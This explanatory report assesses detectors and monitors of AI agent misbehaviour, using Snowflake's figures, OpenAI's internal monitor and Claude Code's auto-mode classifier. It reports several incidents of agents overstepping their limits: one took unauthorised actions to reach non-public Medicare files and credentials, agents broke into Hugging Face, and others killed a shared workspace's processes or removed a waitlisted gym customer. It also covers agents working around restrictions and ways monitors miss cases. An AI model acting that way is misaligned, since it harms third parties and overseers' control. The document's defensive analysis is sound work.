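Before either model reads a session, software removes access keys and replaces users' identities with aliases. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the detector rejects the whole session. Snowflake records these unread sessions separately so that nobody mistakes them for harmless ones.

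The company has published four sets of figures:

| Sessions examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sessions that the detector had flagged | 610 | 21 confirmed, 2 candidates, 26 needing more context, 561 authorised work |
| Engineering staff | about 12,000 | 3 people flagged, 1 real case |
| Security testers | about 6,000 | Possible risks found for every tester, but no alerts once the detector took their permissions into account |
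| Production use | about 18,000 a day | Under 0.2% flagged |

About 1 in 30 flags was real in the review, and 1 in 3 was real in the trial with engineers. These figures are not comparable because the review counted sessions and the trial counted people, so an engineer with ten flagged sessions would count once. The trial's figure also rests on only three people, so one different verdict would change it to 0 in 3 or 2 in 3.

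The detector selected the 610 sessions, and Snowflake does not say how many sessions it screened to find them, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate. If the 2 candidates and the 26 unresolved sessions all proved real, precision would rise to 8 percent. Snowflake warns that the results do not show how accurate the detector is in production.

The production figure amounts to fewer than 36 flags a day. Even if every flag were false, the false-positive rate would be below about 0.2 percent of sessions, much lower than DriftNet's 1.5 percent on synthetic sessions. But the figure does not show how many flags are correct. At the precision found in the review, about one of 36 daily flags would be a real case, compared with about twelve at the precision found in the trial with engineers.

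Missed cases are harder to assess because a review of flagged sessions cannot find mismatches in the others. In its trials, Snowflake also had three reasoning models read every session, including those the detector had passed as harmless, and people reviewed the sessions on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but the company doesn't report how many it found. If all three models made the same mistake about a session, no person would have seen it.

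Some of the 21 confirmed cases may not be task mismatches. The detector also looks for people who use an agent to attack computer systems, and an agent that helps such a user is doing what the user asked. Snowflake says the confirmed cases include both misuse by people and agents that went beyond their requests, but it doesn't say how many there were of each. It also says the detector in this review focuses on misuse by people and is not a general detector of agents departing from their tasks.

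Snowflake plans to offer the detector to customers, so it is reporting on its own product. The 561 false alarms are easier to believe than the low flag rate because they make the product look worse. The one confirmed case among the engineers was worth finding, because an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace.

### What the authorisation records changed

Most of the 561 authorised sessions contained actions that also occur in attacks, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting a system or reviewing its security. The model's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were dangerous, so a stricter threshold would probably not have helped much. The reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to do it.

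In the three-week trial with security testers, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, the detector found potentially risky activity for every participant. Once it took into account records of what each tester had permission to test, it issued no alerts. Similar records might have cleared the two engineers it wrongly flagged, whose development work resembled network enumeration (listing the machines and services on a network).

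The record must also include the limits of the permission. If it only identifies someone as a security tester, the detector may ignore an agent that moves from an approved test system to a customer's database. A detector that exempted all testers would also have produced no alerts in 6,000 sessions. Snowflake could check whether its detector does this by planting sessions that exceed the testers' permissions and counting how many the detector flags, but Snowflake reports no such test.

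### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its employees use. It covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It sent more serious cases to a person, who reviewed them within 30 minutes.

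This is close to the full session record that a judge needs. OpenAI found that its agents could be too eager to get around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, but had found no sign that they had goals beyond the task. The monitor flagged every problem employees had reported independently. This is some evidence about how often the monitor misses problems, but it covers only problems that a person had already noticed. A model that monitors copies of itself might share their blind spots. OpenAI said it ran several monitors on each session, including older models.

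### A miss: the Medicare portal

The 99.9 percent figure was for coding traffic, but OpenAI also ran agents in training and evaluation. On 18 June 2026, one of these agents opened non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this only in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

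Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The task was harmless, but the model had trouble finding the figures and then took unauthorised actions that gave it access to internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read individual patients' records. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

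The access came to light because OpenAI went back through old runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, about eight weeks after the access, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. The review that found it covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs.
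- On 10 September, the team emailed a public address for security reports at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the website had a vulnerability.

Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

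The mismatch was that the agent went beyond what the site offers to the public. The choice of website would not have revealed this, because anyone researching Australian spending on medicines has good reason to visit a Medicare statistics site. The visit would probably have looked normal against a baseline of site types, and a scope derived from the request would have included the site. A judge would have needed to see what the agent sent to the server and ask whether the access was authorised, because the data could well have helped with the task. The access fails the condition about unauthorised consequences in Ning and colleagues' definition.

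According to Information Age, the agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A detector that read the whole session could have treated that attempt as a warning and examined the next steps more closely.

### Weighing the miss against false alarms

If reviewers spent four hours on each of Snowflake's 561 false alarms, in line with Abnormal AI's survey, the reviews would cost about $224,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents, according to Information Age. Its models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 dedicated processors.

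That money paid for a search across all of OpenAI's potential incidents, of which the Medicare case was only one. By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The sum excludes the costs to Australia, whose government started a forensic investigation and a review of its own computer systems. Missing a serious mismatch can therefore cost far more than many false alarms.

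Flagging as much as possible can still lead to missed problems, because people can't read every flag. A detector that flagged 0.2 percent of one billion runs would produce 2 million flags. A company operating at this scale has to let models dismiss most of them, and the models may dismiss some that matter.

OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they interact with the internet in a way they should not. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to report the Medicare breach. Until then, Services Australia did not know it had a vulnerability to fix, and somebody else could have exploited it.

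### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the 52 real dangerous ones. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

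Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This supports the argument that a detector needs the user's request to recognise legitimate work.

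Without tool results, the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user told the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code, which the user had not mentioned. Snowflake's detector mostly made the opposite error, flagging work that somebody had authorised. Working out what the user had permitted seems harder for both detectors than identifying a risky action.

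Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects, and says the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which the classifier missed 81 percent of risky actions across 128 scenarios. This account is second-hand and the testers chose ambiguous requests, so the rate is weak evidence of how the classifier performs in ordinary use.

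### Four responses to a flag

After a detector raises a flag, the software can block the action, return it to the agent for correction, ask the user, or let it run and alert a reviewer. Some products combine these. They differ mainly in how soon they take effect and in what happens when the flag is wrong:

| Response | Delay | Cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The time the check takes, usually seconds | The task may fail |
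| Return it to the agent | The check plus another attempt | Usually one retry |
| Ask the user | Until the user answers | An interruption, and perhaps less attention to the next prompt |
| Alert a reviewer | Minutes to months after the action | The reviewer's time |

Blocking is the most reliable way to prevent harm, provided the detector is right. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve actions in its "hard denials" category, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. When a flag is wrong, the user loses some time, and if nobody is there to take over, the whole job may fail. For example, Claude Code terminates the process if it reaches its limit on refusals while running without a user interface.

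Returning a flagged action to the agent for correction is less disruptive. Agents using DeAction corrected 78 percent of their flagged actions, as measured by DeAction itself. When Claude Code refuses an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier refused the action, and the user decided what to do next.

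An agent may also look for another way to do the same harmful thing after a refusal. The agent in the Medicare case turned to the statistics site after failing to get data elsewhere. The software therefore needs to limit repeated attempts, as Claude Code does, and check each new one.

How sure a detector needs to be also depends on how much harm an unnecessary response does. Suppose a mismatch would do 100 units of harm, an unnecessary retry 1 unit, and ending the session unnecessarily 50. By the break-even formula, C / (C + H), a retry is worthwhile if the probability of a mismatch is above about 1 percent, and ending the session only if it is above 33 percent. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17 percent of the flags from Claude Code's classifier are correct, which would justify a retry but not ending the session.

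At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, with independent errors, a session with 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10 percent chance of at least one refusal. Nobody can tell how useful the refusals were without knowing how long the sessions were or how many refusals were correct.

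Alerting a reviewer leaves the agent's work undisturbed and gives the detector time to read the whole session, but it is the slowest response. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, for example, cannot stop the call that caused the flag. OpenAI's reviews are faster, at 30 minutes, but the bank visit in the running example would be over long before then.

The recipient can add to the delay, as Services Australia did when it left the email unread. An early report may also be wrong. OpenAI wrote in its first email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but later stated that the model had accessed some. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI should have informed the affected organisations sooner, even with partial information. A reviewer can do this by reporting what the log shows so far and correcting the report later.

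### Users who approve by habit

Asking the user brings in the person who knows what the request meant, but that person may not read the question. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August the rate was 97 percent. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if only 1 in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action.

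Other evidence makes it more likely that users approve permission prompts out of habit. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do push back on some questions, though they may reject plans for reasons other than safety, such as disliking the proposed design. About half of active command-line users have also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts turned off.

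Anthropic's study is more direct, because each paid tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers blocked far fewer of these commands than the classifier did. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of those 116. In this study, adding a person's approval to the classifier would have caught very few of the commands it missed.

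The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

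Confirmation prompts are more likely to work if they are rare and concern something the user can easily judge. Chrome reserves them for steps such as opening a bank's website or signing in with a saved password. Someone who has asked for a summary of a story about trams can see at once that a bank login is out of place. A long command that an agent wants to run halfway through a coding task is much harder to judge.

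### Reversible and irreversible actions

When an action is easy to undo, the agent can usually go ahead and a reviewer can deal with mistakes later. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent edit files inside a project without running the classifier, because developers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. If such an edit is flagged, a retry or a later review is enough.

The check has to come before an agent deletes the only copy of a file, sends money or publishes private data, because an alert afterwards can only help to limit the damage. If the request gives no support for the action, blocking it is the better response. If the request is ambiguous, the software should ask the user. When no user is present, it should pause the task or refuse the action.

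It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, discusses a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. This affected a person who had no part in the request, even though changing a gym booking sounds minor and easy to undo.

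Letting an agent read files also needs care, because private data it reads may end up in its context and in the log, and the agent could pass the data on in a later step. Much of the concern about the Medicare case was over what the agent had read. Claude Code lets its agent read files without a check by the classifier, on the grounds that reading cannot change anything.

In the running example, opening the bank's login page (line 3) is easy to reverse, because the agent can close the page. The software could return that action to the agent with a reminder that the task is to summarise a tram story. If the agent tries to sign in anyway (line 4), the software should block the attempt or ask the user, because the next page contains the user's payments.

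Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study suggests they should do so before they tire of prompts, since the testers caught less as their sessions went on. A company can help by letting the software handle routine, reversible actions, so that reviewers see few requests and have time to read them.
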